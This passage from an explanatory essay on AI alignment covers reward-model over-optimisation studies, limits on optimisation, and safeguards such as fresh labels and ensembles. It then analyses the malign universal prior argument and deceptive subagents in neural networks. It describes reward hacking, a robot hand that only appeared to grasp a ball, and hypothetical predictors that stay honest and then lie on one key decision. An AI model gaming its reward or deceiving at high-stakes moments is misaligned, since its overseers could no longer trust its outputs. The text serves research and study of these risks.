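Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because errors may depend on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, a predictor is exactly right about very good and very bad plans. It errs only on middling plans, those within one standard deviation of the average, and these errors have a standard deviation of 2. Suppose it gives a plan a score of 6. Only about one plan in a billion has a true quality that high. A middling plan can get the same score only if the error is at least 5, and errors that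 large occur for about one middling plan in 160. The plan is therefore almost certainly middling, and demanding even higher scores won't help.

### What happens to over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in reward models for language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

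One optimisation method was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the true score rose at first and then fell while the small reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true gain followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

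Independent normal errors can't produce this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn to prefer length, and optimisation can then produce answers so long that they are worse. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality, which would explain how light-tailed errors can produce a decline.

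A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports similar declines for methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and for methods that select among finished answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how much data a given amount of search requires. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The team tested the smaller models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n selection achieved at any n.

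This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when the team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

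Aouad and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain in standard deviations is at most

√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the proportion of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and search is unlimited, the limit is about 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises it by only 37%. The derivation treats the quality of each answer as independent, so comparisons reveal nothing about answers that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalise, although the experiments suggest that their returns diminish in a similar way.

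Both studies used a large reward model in place of a human, so they show what happens when one model imperfectly imitates another. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### A fixed target and a very capable planner

The worst result in these experiments was a bad answer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective will tend to cause a catastrophe.

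They compare a robot running an untrained neural network, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that perfectly pursues a randomly chosen goal and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes. A system that knows nothing is therefore safe, and a wrong objective becomes dangerous when the system is competent at pursuing it.

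Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, which makes D about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two plans supplies at most one bit, so Hugh would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. The number is so large because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify enough of them that at least one is likely to be achievable.

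The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns everything about that environment and finds the best policy for the objective. The objective scores only outcomes, and knowing which outcomes are possible doesn't help determine which are good. The most restrictive assumption is that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Learning that Hugh hates running the hospital dry in July would then be no evidence about whether he hates it in August.

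Machine learning works because this assumption of independence is false. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same value throughout each group but independent values between groups. They argue that grouping would help little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. However, human preferences have much more structure than this. A short principle such as "Don't let patients die of thirst" rules out an enormous variety of outcomes. If a predictor learns such principles reliably, it may need far less information than the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore a poor estimate of how many ratings Hugh must supply, but it shows how much a safe fixed objective depends on generalisation.

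Marklund and colleagues also prove that under mild conditions, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some objective to some limited degree does better than the best ignorant policy. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that degree. The researchers leave open whether a system that keeps updating its objective would avoid catastrophe.

### Fresh labels

The most direct safeguard is for Hugh to rate the plans the planner currently favours. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans and normal errors, suppose Hugh examines the ten highest-scoring plans, judges them correctly and picks the best. The expected true quality of his pick is about 3.0, compared with 2.3 if the planner takes the top-scoring plan. With the heavy-tailed errors, the top ten are little better than ten plans picked at random, and the best of them has an expected quality of about 1.5. Ten careful judgments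 therefore help a great deal in either case. Adding them to the training data would also teach the predictor about the kinds of plans the planner now favours.

Developers often do this in rounds, by optimising for a while, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final true score. Ten rounds would add 2.3βd, and a hundred would add 4.6βd. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also predicts that using more rounds wouldn't reduce the ordinary disappointment caused by random errors.

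New labels may also drive the planner towards mistakes that are harder to spot. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models to score well under written rules in 72 simulated social settings. Whenever a model found a gap in the rules, the researchers added a rule to close it, but the models then found subtler gaps, and the process didn't converge. This is only indirect evidence about Hugh's ratings, because a learned predictor, unlike a set of written rules, can generalise from one correction to similar plans. New labels also help only if the planner hasn't tampered with them.

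### Ensembles and lower-bound scores

A designer can train several predictors and compare their outputs. Suppose four predictors rate the August drainage at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.7, so a planner that acts on any rating above 0.5 would drain the basin. If it used the lowest rating instead, it would leave the basin full. A less drastic lower bound is the average minus some multiple of the spread. Wide disagreement can also be a reason to ask Hugh.

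An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. The table again uses the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, with scores averaged over four predictors that each have a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1.

| Errors of the four predictors | Expected true quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.9 |
| Half the error variance shared | 2.5 |
| Identical | 2.3 |

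In the middle row, even an unlimited number of predictors would raise the quality to only about 2.6, because averaging can't remove the shared half. Predictors trained on the same wet winters could all rate the August drainage 0.9, so taking the lowest rating would still give 0.9.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or cautious scores reduced over-optimisation. The title of one says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also cite a proof that a cautious estimate can succeed where the most likely estimate fails, if the comparisons cover the relevant answers. Hugh's ratings don't meet that condition for the August drainage, which is why it is a problem.

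Dragan recommends a similar caution, in which the system keeps a range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one. A system that has learned only that a little of something is good would then remain unsure whether a lot of it is. She adds that this doesn't correct systematic bias in the feedback. Cautious scores also make a planner avoid unfamiliar plans, including some that Hugh would have loved.

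### Limits on search

A planner that considers fewer plans is less likely to find one that the predictor greatly overrates. How many it should consider depends on how much data the predictor was trained on. On theoretical grounds, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would justify considering perhaps three to ten times as many plans.

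Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the true score of models that had moved equally far from their original behaviour, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

A limit on KL divergence can also fail to limit the harm. Suppose one output in a million has an error above 1,000, and training makes such outputs appear 1% of the time. The average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half the roughly 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score while staying as close as desired to its original behaviour.

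One proposed solution is to bound the scores. Hugh's ratings already lie between 0 and 1, so no single error can dominate an average. But a planner that takes only the top plan uses only the order of the scores, and compressing them into a fixed range leaves that order unchanged. Bounds can also hide large stakes. If a day of low water pressure and a poisoned reservoir both rate close to 0, a planner maximising the average rating will treat them as almost equally bad.

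In practice, it is hard to know when to stop searching, because the predicted score keeps rising after the true score has started to fall. Hugh could rate the winning plans from searches of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and the town could use the largest search that still improved his ratings. This would detect a gradual decline, but a rare, disastrous plan might not appear in the test.

### Training against a planner that seeks errors

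The designer could look for the predictor's worst mistakes before the real planner finds them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) develops a method for doing this with simulators, which are learned models of how an environment behaves. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that an optimiser learns to exploit repeatedly.

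Their method is a game in which one player searches for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to minimize that difference. Dann and colleagues show that the first player's task is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step, so existing algorithms can perform the search. In simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained entirely in the resulting simulators performed close to the best possible in the real environment.

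Dann and colleagues propose applying the same idea to reward models. For Hugh, an adversarial planner would search for plans where H(x) and Ĥ(x) differ most, and he would rate the plans it found. The August drainage might be among the first. However, the search depends on detecting when the predictor is wrong, and on an unfamiliar plan only Hugh can judge that. A robot can try a movement thousands of times and observe what happens, but Hugh can't carefully rate thousands of strange plans. The method also finds only the errors its adversary can find, and a more capable planner may later find others.

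### When the plan is new to Hugh too

All of these safeguards treat Hugh's rating as the correct answer, but a plan can be as unfamiliar to him as it is to the predictor. Suppose the planner proposes reversing the flow through half the town's pipes every night, which nobody has ever done. Hugh reads an honest description, can't think of an objection, and enters 0.8. Retraining makes the predictor output 0.8 as well, but nobody has learned whether the old pipes can withstand the nightly reversals.

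Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited because the large reward model was right by definition. With real people, over-optimisation can also exploit the difference between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

The earlier calculation also applies to a predictor that matches Hugh perfectly, if X is Hugh's own error, independent of quality and with the same standard deviation as before. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans would again score 4.6 and have an expected quality of 2.3. Hugh's errors are probably larger on strange plans than on familiar ones, so a search through many plans would tend to select strange ones that he overrates.

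More time and help would correct some of Hugh's mistakes. An engineer could calculate the pressure in the pipes, and the town could reverse the flow in a single street for a week. But a trial can't settle how much risk to the hospital the savings would justify, and some plans have no small or reversible version. Of those, the town could allow only the ones similar to plans whose results Hugh has already seen, but it would then give up any better plans that differ more.

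## The argument that an ideal predictor's prior is malign

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that a perfect reasoner weighing every possible explanation of Hugh's ratings could make worse errors than an imperfect one, because it might assign much of its prior probability to malign hypotheses.

The debate since then has mostly taken place on internet forums. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. In one of these posts, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) said the argument had never made sense to them.

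### The universal prior

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives every computer program a weight of 2^(−K) before any data arrive, where K is the program's length in bits. The probability of a sequence of digits is the total weight of the programs that print it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of someone who has seen 0101 and wants to predict the next digit. The probability of a 1 is the total weight of the programs that print 01011, divided by the total weight of those that print 01010 or 01011.

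The ideal predictor takes Hugh's past ratings as a string of digits and discards every program that gets any of them wrong. Each remaining program keeps its weight of 2^(−K). The predictor then combines these programs' predictions of his next rating in proportion to their weights.

Small differences in length therefore matter a great deal. A program 10 bits shorter than another has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so if only those two fit the data, the shorter one holds 99.9% of the posterior. A 20-bit advantage multiplies the weight by about a million, and a 30-bit advantage by about a billion. Running time does not affect a program's weight, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years before printing its first digit outweighs a slightly longer program that finishes in a second.

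*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two well-known problems with this prior. A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it (roughly, on the programming language), and no program can compute the prior exactly. The usual replies are that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. The paper argues that these replies are in tension.

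More data may not help a system whose actions determine what it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using a universal prior, doesn't explore enough to correct a bad choice of machine, so the resulting bias can last indefinitely. Theorists still find the universal prior useful because it includes every explanation that a computer could express. Christiano's argument depends on this too, because some of those explanations contain people.

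### The premises

The argument, as Xu reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of those universes.
2. Some of that life wants to influence what happens in other universes.
3. It can work out where people base important decisions on the universal prior, and what data those people will have.
4. It can make its own universe contain a copy of those data followed by a prediction of its choosing. A program that describes this universe and reads out the copy may be shorter than an honest program for the same data.
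5. Programs of this kind may therefore hold much of the posterior when an important decision arrives.

The universes in this argument are mathematical. A program that specifies a universe's laws and starting state determines everything that happens in it, including what its inhabitants think and do. To produce output, the program also needs an instruction for where to look, such as "read this spot every thousand steps". Inhabitants who work out which spots have short descriptions can control those spots and so choose what the program prints. They gain influence only because a reasoner in another universe gives weight to the program that describes them, since no signal travels between universes.

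Xu uses an analogy to explain how such a detour could shorten a program. In a programming language where you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks, the shortest program for nearly every task puts ordinary code inside quotation marks and adds one command to run it. If the outer language had safety features, these programs would all bypass them.

Xu then considers what a program could simulate to predict a person's typing: the person's surroundings, the Earth, or our whole universe from the beginning. The universe probably has a shorter description than the Earth, because its starting state was simpler than the Earth is now. But a program that simulates the universe must also pick out one person's keyboard from everything in it, and the instructions for that may be very long. The remaining option is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.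 They can work out how to find the keyboard by reasoning, so the program doesn't have to include those instructions.

### A lie after 10,000 honest ratings

Suppose an ideal predictor has 10,000 of Hugh's ratings. An honest program that reproduces them is 1,000,000 bits long. A malign program that is 999,990 bits long also reproduces them, because the agents inside it have worked out what Hugh would enter.

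Before the first rating arrives, the malign program has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. After 10,000 ratings it still does, since neither has made a mistake. Then the planner proposes the August drainage. The honest program predicts 0.2 and the malign program predicts 0.9, so the weighted average is

(1,024 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2) / 1,025 ≈ 0.90

If the malign program were instead 10 bits longer than the honest one, the same calculation would give 0.20. Both programs have the same record, so the result depends on which is shorter.

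Xu argues that a program can predict honestly 10,000 times and then lie without containing an extra instruction to lie. This responds to the natural objection that such an instruction would make the program longer than one that stays honest. The program contains laws of physics and a starting state, and the agents who evolve there decide on their own to predict well and then deceive. Similarly, a description of our universe's early state would not need a separate line for each lie that people later tell.

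The reservoir's drainage stands in for a decision about the goals of a powerful AI system. Beings in another universe would hardly care about one town's reservoir, but they would be far more interested in a predictor whose answers set those goals.

### Whether anyone would bother

Xu estimated how short a program for a universe with intelligent life could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few rules. In the most favourable language, the rules take about 4 bytes. Xu allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for reading the output, and put the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Xu also guessed that the data leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so the code for the universe itself would be a tiny part of any program that reproduced the data.

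The 8-byte figure depends on some pattern in an eight-by-eight square growing into intelligent life. Nobody has shown this, but even 800 bytes would be small beside a million. A larger problem is that the estimate barely covers the rest of the million bytes. Both programs have to account for Hugh's data, and a difference of 10 bits in how they do it would decide which one gets more weight.

Xu argues that the simulators can specialise, because they don't need to predict well in every universe. They can ignore universes where nobody uses the universal prior, and universes whose version of it makes the simulators' own world take many bits to describe. Xu guesses that this second restriction alone leaves one universe in a million to one in a billion, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important enough to be worth influencing. Together these guesses give the simulators an advantage of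 between 10^9 and 10^12, or about 30 to 40 bits. An honest program could gain the same advantage if it contained the instruction "find someone making an important decision with the universal prior". But it would have to define those words in very few bits, while the simulators need no extra bits because they already understand them.

Simulating other universes would take computing power that the simulators could otherwise use for things they enjoy. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed while the influence may extend to many universes, and that some civilisations would have far more computing power than others. But Xu accepts that the amount could be large if a prediction depends on precise historical detail. Hugh's forms reflect such detail, including particular winters, contractors and whatever he had heard that morning.

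Civilisations with different values might also push a prediction in opposite directions and cancel out. Xu thinks this can't be relied on, because weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe may outweigh all the others. Civilisations in a hundred equally simple universes could also share influence without cancelling out, if each intervened in a given decision with a 1% chance.

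Another objection is that the easiest instruction for where a program should read its output is to start at the beginning of time, when nobody is alive to control what it reads. Christiano replies, as Xu reports, that the honest program has the same problem. It has to start reading when Hugh fills in his first form, and that moment is no easier to describe.

### Counting the bits

Before writing *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth had rejected the argument because the universal prior seemed to be correct. On that view, if the prior gave serious weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, then so should we, and nobody had been attacked. The essay calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. It also quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who had responded to an earlier version of Wyeth's case.

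Wei Dai assumed, for simplicity, that both universes have the same laws of physics and differ only in how they start.

| Part of the program | Data from the real town | Data from a simulated town |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | the shared laws | the shared laws |
| Starting conditions | Predictoria's | Adversaria's |
| Where to read the data | the real town | one simulation of the town |

The two programs should be about equally long, because the simulators and their technology develop from the starting conditions and neither program has to describe them. Wei Dai concluded that if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulated towns will together far outweigh the real one. This conclusion also requires that civilisations at Predictoria's stage fairly often go on to run such simulations.

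The figure of a trillion matters less than it seems to, because picking out one item from a trillion generally takes about 40 extra bits, which divide a program's weight by about a trillion. A participant in the discussion under Wyeth's essay likewise denied that a trillion simulations would carry a trillion times the weight of one. Wei Dai's comparison is therefore a much stronger reason to expect rough equality than to expect the simulations to dominate.

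Wyeth adds that the program for a tampered simulation must also specify when the tampering happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so a reasoner that has passed through many of them without any tampering should gradually conclude that it isn't in that kind of simulation. However, this might take many years, and the important decisions could come first.

Wyeth's change of mind came from noticing that the universal prior leaves out a fact we know: any predictor we build will run on a computer that people made. The prior allows the data to come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from an inhabited planet and a machine that someone is consulting. The simulators are only interested in places where somebody makes decisions, so their program can specify most of this without extra bits.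 Wyeth compares the result to a bad argument for God: it is surprising that I am a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with me in mind.

The change of mind was only partial. Wyeth lists what the argument still demands of Adversaria:

- It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it.
- Life must probably evolve early, because very late times can take many bits to describe.
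- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a lot of computing power, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators whose behaviour they can't compute.

Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, and its reasoner must be able to work out what the simulators want. Wyeth no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

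Xu replies to such lists that the argument requires only one suitable universe, and that there are infinitely many programs to choose from. That is true, but a universe that meets every requirement may have a longer description than one that meets only a few, and its weight in the prior halves with each extra bit. Nobody has calculated the total weight for either side, and rough estimates can't settle the question because 10 bits are enough to move the August rating from 0.2 to 0.9.

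Charlie Steiner accepted the argument but thought it hardly mattered, as shown by the title of his 2022 LessWrong post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* The best reason to agree is that nobody has a machine that computes the universal prior, so nobody's decisions depend on it. Whether similar computable priors share the problem is a separate question. The simulators' advantage should also shrink if such machines became common. If only one person in a universe consults the universal prior, that fact identifies them, but if a billion people do, identifying one of them takes about 30 more bits.

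### What a limit on total error permits

The universal prior comes with a guarantee that seems to rule malign hypotheses out. Suppose an honest program K bits long generates the data. The prior gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the program gives it. Measure error in bits, so that giving the truth a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and giving it 1/1,024 costs 10. Then, over any amount of data,

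total error of the universal prior ≤ total error of the honest program + K

A commenter on Wyeth's essay defended a computable version of the ideal predictor, which considers only programs below some length and running time. The same kind of error bound holds relative to any program within those limits. According to this argument, agents inside the prior can't mislead the predictor for long if its total error is finite.

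Another participant answered that they don't need to. Agents who predict well nearly all the time also satisfy the bound, and they can choose when to make their errors. In Hugh's case the honest program is a million bits long, so the bound permits a million bits of error. If the predictor follows the malign program on the August drainage and then receives Hugh's true rating of 0.2, the error is about 10 bits. The malign program is then permanently eliminated, but the bound allows 99,999 more errors of that size.

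The correction also comes too late if the town has already drained the basin, and never comes if nobody asks Hugh. So the reply is right about what the mathematics allows, but it also shows that the simulators depend on an important decision that nobody checks in time. If Hugh rated every important plan before the town acted on it, a malign hypothesis could still waste his time, but it could not lead the town to drain the basin.

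### A version without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, maintains that the argument doesn't depend on program lengths. In Matolcsi's example, humanity has a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Aliens demand territory, and the government asks the oracle how likely the President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity fights, and how likely if it gives in. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would approve.

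But the oracle considers how easily an advanced civilisation could simulate an oracle at a moment like this. There might be millions of simulated moments for each real one, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It infers that a likely purpose of the simulation is to influence real oracles that reason in the same way. It estimates that typical simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and would show it a satisfied President only if it had recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of giving in, and the real government hands over the territory.

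The question in this story is about someone's future approval, as with a preference oracle. In Matolcsi's version the simulators prevail by running many simulations, and in Christiano's by having a short description. Matolcsi connects the two by pointing out that an infinite universe may contain infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so a reasoner needs some way of weighting them, such as the universal prior, before it can assign probabilities.

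The people the oracle advises also have evidence that it lacks. A farmer whose land goes to the aliens has good evidence of not being in a simulation aimed at the oracle, since nobody running one would need to simulate the farmer's life in detail. The oracle has only its own observations, and a simulation could supply those with little compute and without including the farmer.

A reviewer commenting under Xu's essay similarly concludes that the argument requires a reasoner that favours simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is clever enough to estimate what simulators want. Another commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any theory about simulators, however good it sounded, because they would always doubt whether to reason that way at all. That is a sensible human reaction, and a system that learned to reason from people might share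 it. An ideal reasoner with a universal prior would not, because the lengths of the programs determine its confidence.

Matolcsi's version is easier to follow, and it shows that replacing the universal prior might not solve the problem. But it only works if the oracle takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, estimates the values of unseen civilisations, and acts on that estimate. Matolcsi thinks this probably won't matter in the real world in the intermediate term, and that a truthful oracle is hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

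### Judgments that nobody can check

The argument is strongest against schemes that rely on a hypothetical person. The town can check predictions of Hugh's ordinary ratings by asking him, and it can check predictions of his considered judgment by taking a few days of his time. But nobody can check what he would conclude after centuries of reflection, or what he would have replied on the altered Monday that QACI describes. A malign hypothesis about his ordinary ratings can avoid losing weight only if its false predictions are limited to questions that nobody will check. When the target is hypothetical, nobody can check any of the predictions, so they can all be false without the hypothesis losing weight.

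Some of these schemes also make the prior part of the goal. QACI and one version of Christiano's 2012 construction both favour short programs when they identify the person. If such a scheme selected a malign program, the AI's goal would be whatever that program output. An AI that used the universal prior only to make forecasts could revise its beliefs on discovering this, but an AI whose goal refers to the prior could understand what had gone wrong and still have no reason to act differently.

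The stakes of a decision would also attract simulators. Xu describes Christiano's suggestion that humanity could, as a last resort, use the universal prior to construct a utility function and let it control the entire future. Hardly any decision could matter more to outsiders, so Xu expects the resulting function to represent the values of some simulated universe. Human values might get a share if the civilisations involved bargained with one another, but relying on that would be risky.

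### Changing the prior

The speed prior penalizes running time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps to a program's length. A program that runs for 2^100 steps, for example, has about 100 bits added to its length. This should reduce the weight of programs containing the simulators, who have to evolve, discover their own physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. It also reduces the weight of a benign program that simulates our universe from the beginning, so the program with the most weight is likely to be a quick, approximate model of Hugh. Xu warns that a program containing a universe with very fast inhabitants might still have more weight. Xu also reports an argument by Hubinger that a program can be fast overall while parts of it are slower than they could be, which would leave those parts some time to pursue aims of their own.

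Another proposal is to choose the version of the universal prior at random. The town might pick the machine using a century of daily rainfall records. Simulators without enough computing power to reproduce those records wouldn't know which version the town was using, so they couldn't favour universes where their own description is short. On Xu's guesses, they would lose 20 to 30 bits. The proposal fails if some simulators can reproduce the records with little computation, or if simulators in different universes coordinate.

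Wyeth's diagnosis suggests a more thorough repair, a prior that assumes the reasoner is a physical part of the world it predicts. The honest program would then no longer be penalized for specifying that its data reach a machine that someone built. One attempt is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Its hypotheses describe the physical world directly, so they need no extra rules connecting that world to one machine's stream of data. The "infra-Bayesian" part lets a reasoner keep a set of probability distributions for things it can't model. In an example from the podcast, a reasoner that doesn't understand the digits it sees on odd-numbered days can allow for many possible frequencies instead of committing to 50–50. Removing the connecting rules would take away one large advantage of malign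 hypotheses, but some could remain.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers giving more weight to reasoners whose decisions influence a large part of their universe. A real Earth might shape the future of a galaxy, while a copy that aliens keep in a kind of zoo would not. But someone has to specify which parts of a universe count as important, and aliens could exploit a mistake, for example by giving their zoo Earth control of a region that is worthless to them but scores highly on the measure. Specifying importance without such mistakes would already solve part of the problem the preference oracle was meant to solve.

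### Refusing to be influenced

Some people would leave the prior alone and change how the system acts on it. Matolcsi argues that the government in the story asked for the wrong thing when it asked for a probability. Suppose the predictor believes there is a 99.9% chance that it is in a simulation, where Hugh's recorded rating of the drainage will be 0.9, and a 0.1% chance that it is in the real town, where he will enter 0.2. Its forecast is 0.90. But the decision matters far more in the real town, say a million times more. Weighting each case by its importance as well as its probability gives

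(0.999 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.2) / (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.20

The simulators have barely changed the answer. Matolcsi says that a sensible person already bets as though living in the real world, because money won in a simulation that is about to end is worth nothing. But for a preference oracle, the factor of a million is itself a value judgment, which the designer would have to get from somewhere other than the oracle. A strong enough prior in favour of simulations could still outweigh it.

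In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, one participant proposed that the agent should always refuse to do what simulators want. Simulators simulate an agent only if they expect it to comply, so an agent that never would can conclude that nobody is simulating it. This resembles refusing to pay blackmailers so that nobody tries blackmail. Ordinary causal reasoning doesn't deter simulators in this way, because if an agent believes that 99.9% of its copies live in simulations that reward obedience, obeying looks like the best way to cause a good result.

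The reply was that every decision theory needs a model of the situation, and the model comes from the prior. An agent with malign hypotheses in its prior would expect most of its available actions to turn out terribly, but would not recognize those hypotheses as malign. It would need some other belief to justify setting that expectation aside. The participant who had proposed refusal answered that the agent's model should include its own policy, so a policy of refusal should lower the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. That might work for an agent that reasons explicitly about simulators, but the participant conceded that nobody has worked out the mathematics for such reasoning.

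In Hugh's town, a policy of never giving in to simulators would also have to be in the predictor to work. The planner chooses what to do, but it receives only a number from the predictor, and a rating of 0.9 looks the same whichever hypothesis produced it. A planner with this policy could therefore still drain the basin.

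## Whether the malign-prior argument applies to trained neural networks

Hugh's predictor would be a neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the network's prediction with the rating Hugh entered, then makes a small change to each parameter, called a gradient update, so that the network is more likely to predict that rating.

This procedure doesn't weigh universes against each other, so a malign hypothesis would have to take another form. Training would have to produce a subagent, a process inside the network that has its own aim, predicts Hugh well enough to survive training, and can recognise which decisions are worth corrupting. In the example of Hugh's town, the subagent would produce the false 0.9 for the August drainage.

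### A fixed amount of computation

Sceptics object that the universal prior describes the wrong kind of search. The prior covers programs of every length and running time, whereas developers fix a network's structure, size and running time before training starts. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) draws a similar contrast. Transformers, the networks behind language models, learn numerical representations of words and combine information from the context. They don't list the programs that might have produced that context. A network that performs a trillion operations per rating can't simulate a universe in which life evolves, whatever its parameters. It might still conclude by reasoning that simulators exist, as the oracle in Matolcsi's story did.

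People who worry about hidden aims reply that the argument also applies to fixed-size networks, because many settings of the parameters fit Hugh's winter forms and some of those settings may contain a subagent. They are right that some may, but the argument then depends on how often training reaches settings with a subagent, which nobody has worked out.

The forum writer nostalgebraist argues that even the original simulators would lack the computing power they need. To choose a useful lie, they must know how the predictor will behave. But the predictor runs many programs, including the one that contains the simulators, so they would have to simulate themselves, along with a great many irrelevant galaxies. Their simulation would run slower than their own world, so it would reach the moment when the predictor reads their output only after that moment had passed. The simulators could therefore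 influence the universal prior but not work out what it contains. They could understand a predictor built for practical use, but whoever built it would favour fast programs, as the speed prior does, so the simulators could not influence it.

A participant in the discussion replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what officials look for and where the other experts are weak, without simulating any of them. Another participant pointed out that the other nine can do the same, so the first expert needs some advantage over them.

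The defender of the argument accepted that no subagent could predict better than a predictor that makes the best possible use of its computing power. But real algorithms are rarely that efficient, and a wasteful search can find an efficient algorithm. Suppose most of Hugh's network compares each plan with similar past forms, while one small part has learned to work out which customers would lose water. Training would make the network rely more and more on that part because doing so makes the predictions more accurate. A small process could gain control of the output in this way, though this doesn't explain why it would have any goal other than accuracy.

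They also disagreed about how much an ideal predictor can tell us about real ones. Nostalgebraist compared the difference between the two to the layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing, which is thin but changes how the wing and the air interact. The defender pointed to chess programs that play well even though they assume random moves far ahead. Neither comparison settles the disagreement without a formal model of a predictor that contains simulators of itself.

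### What a subagent could learn about its effects

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training favors good imitations. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that any argument to the contrary needs careful support for every step, and they examine six.

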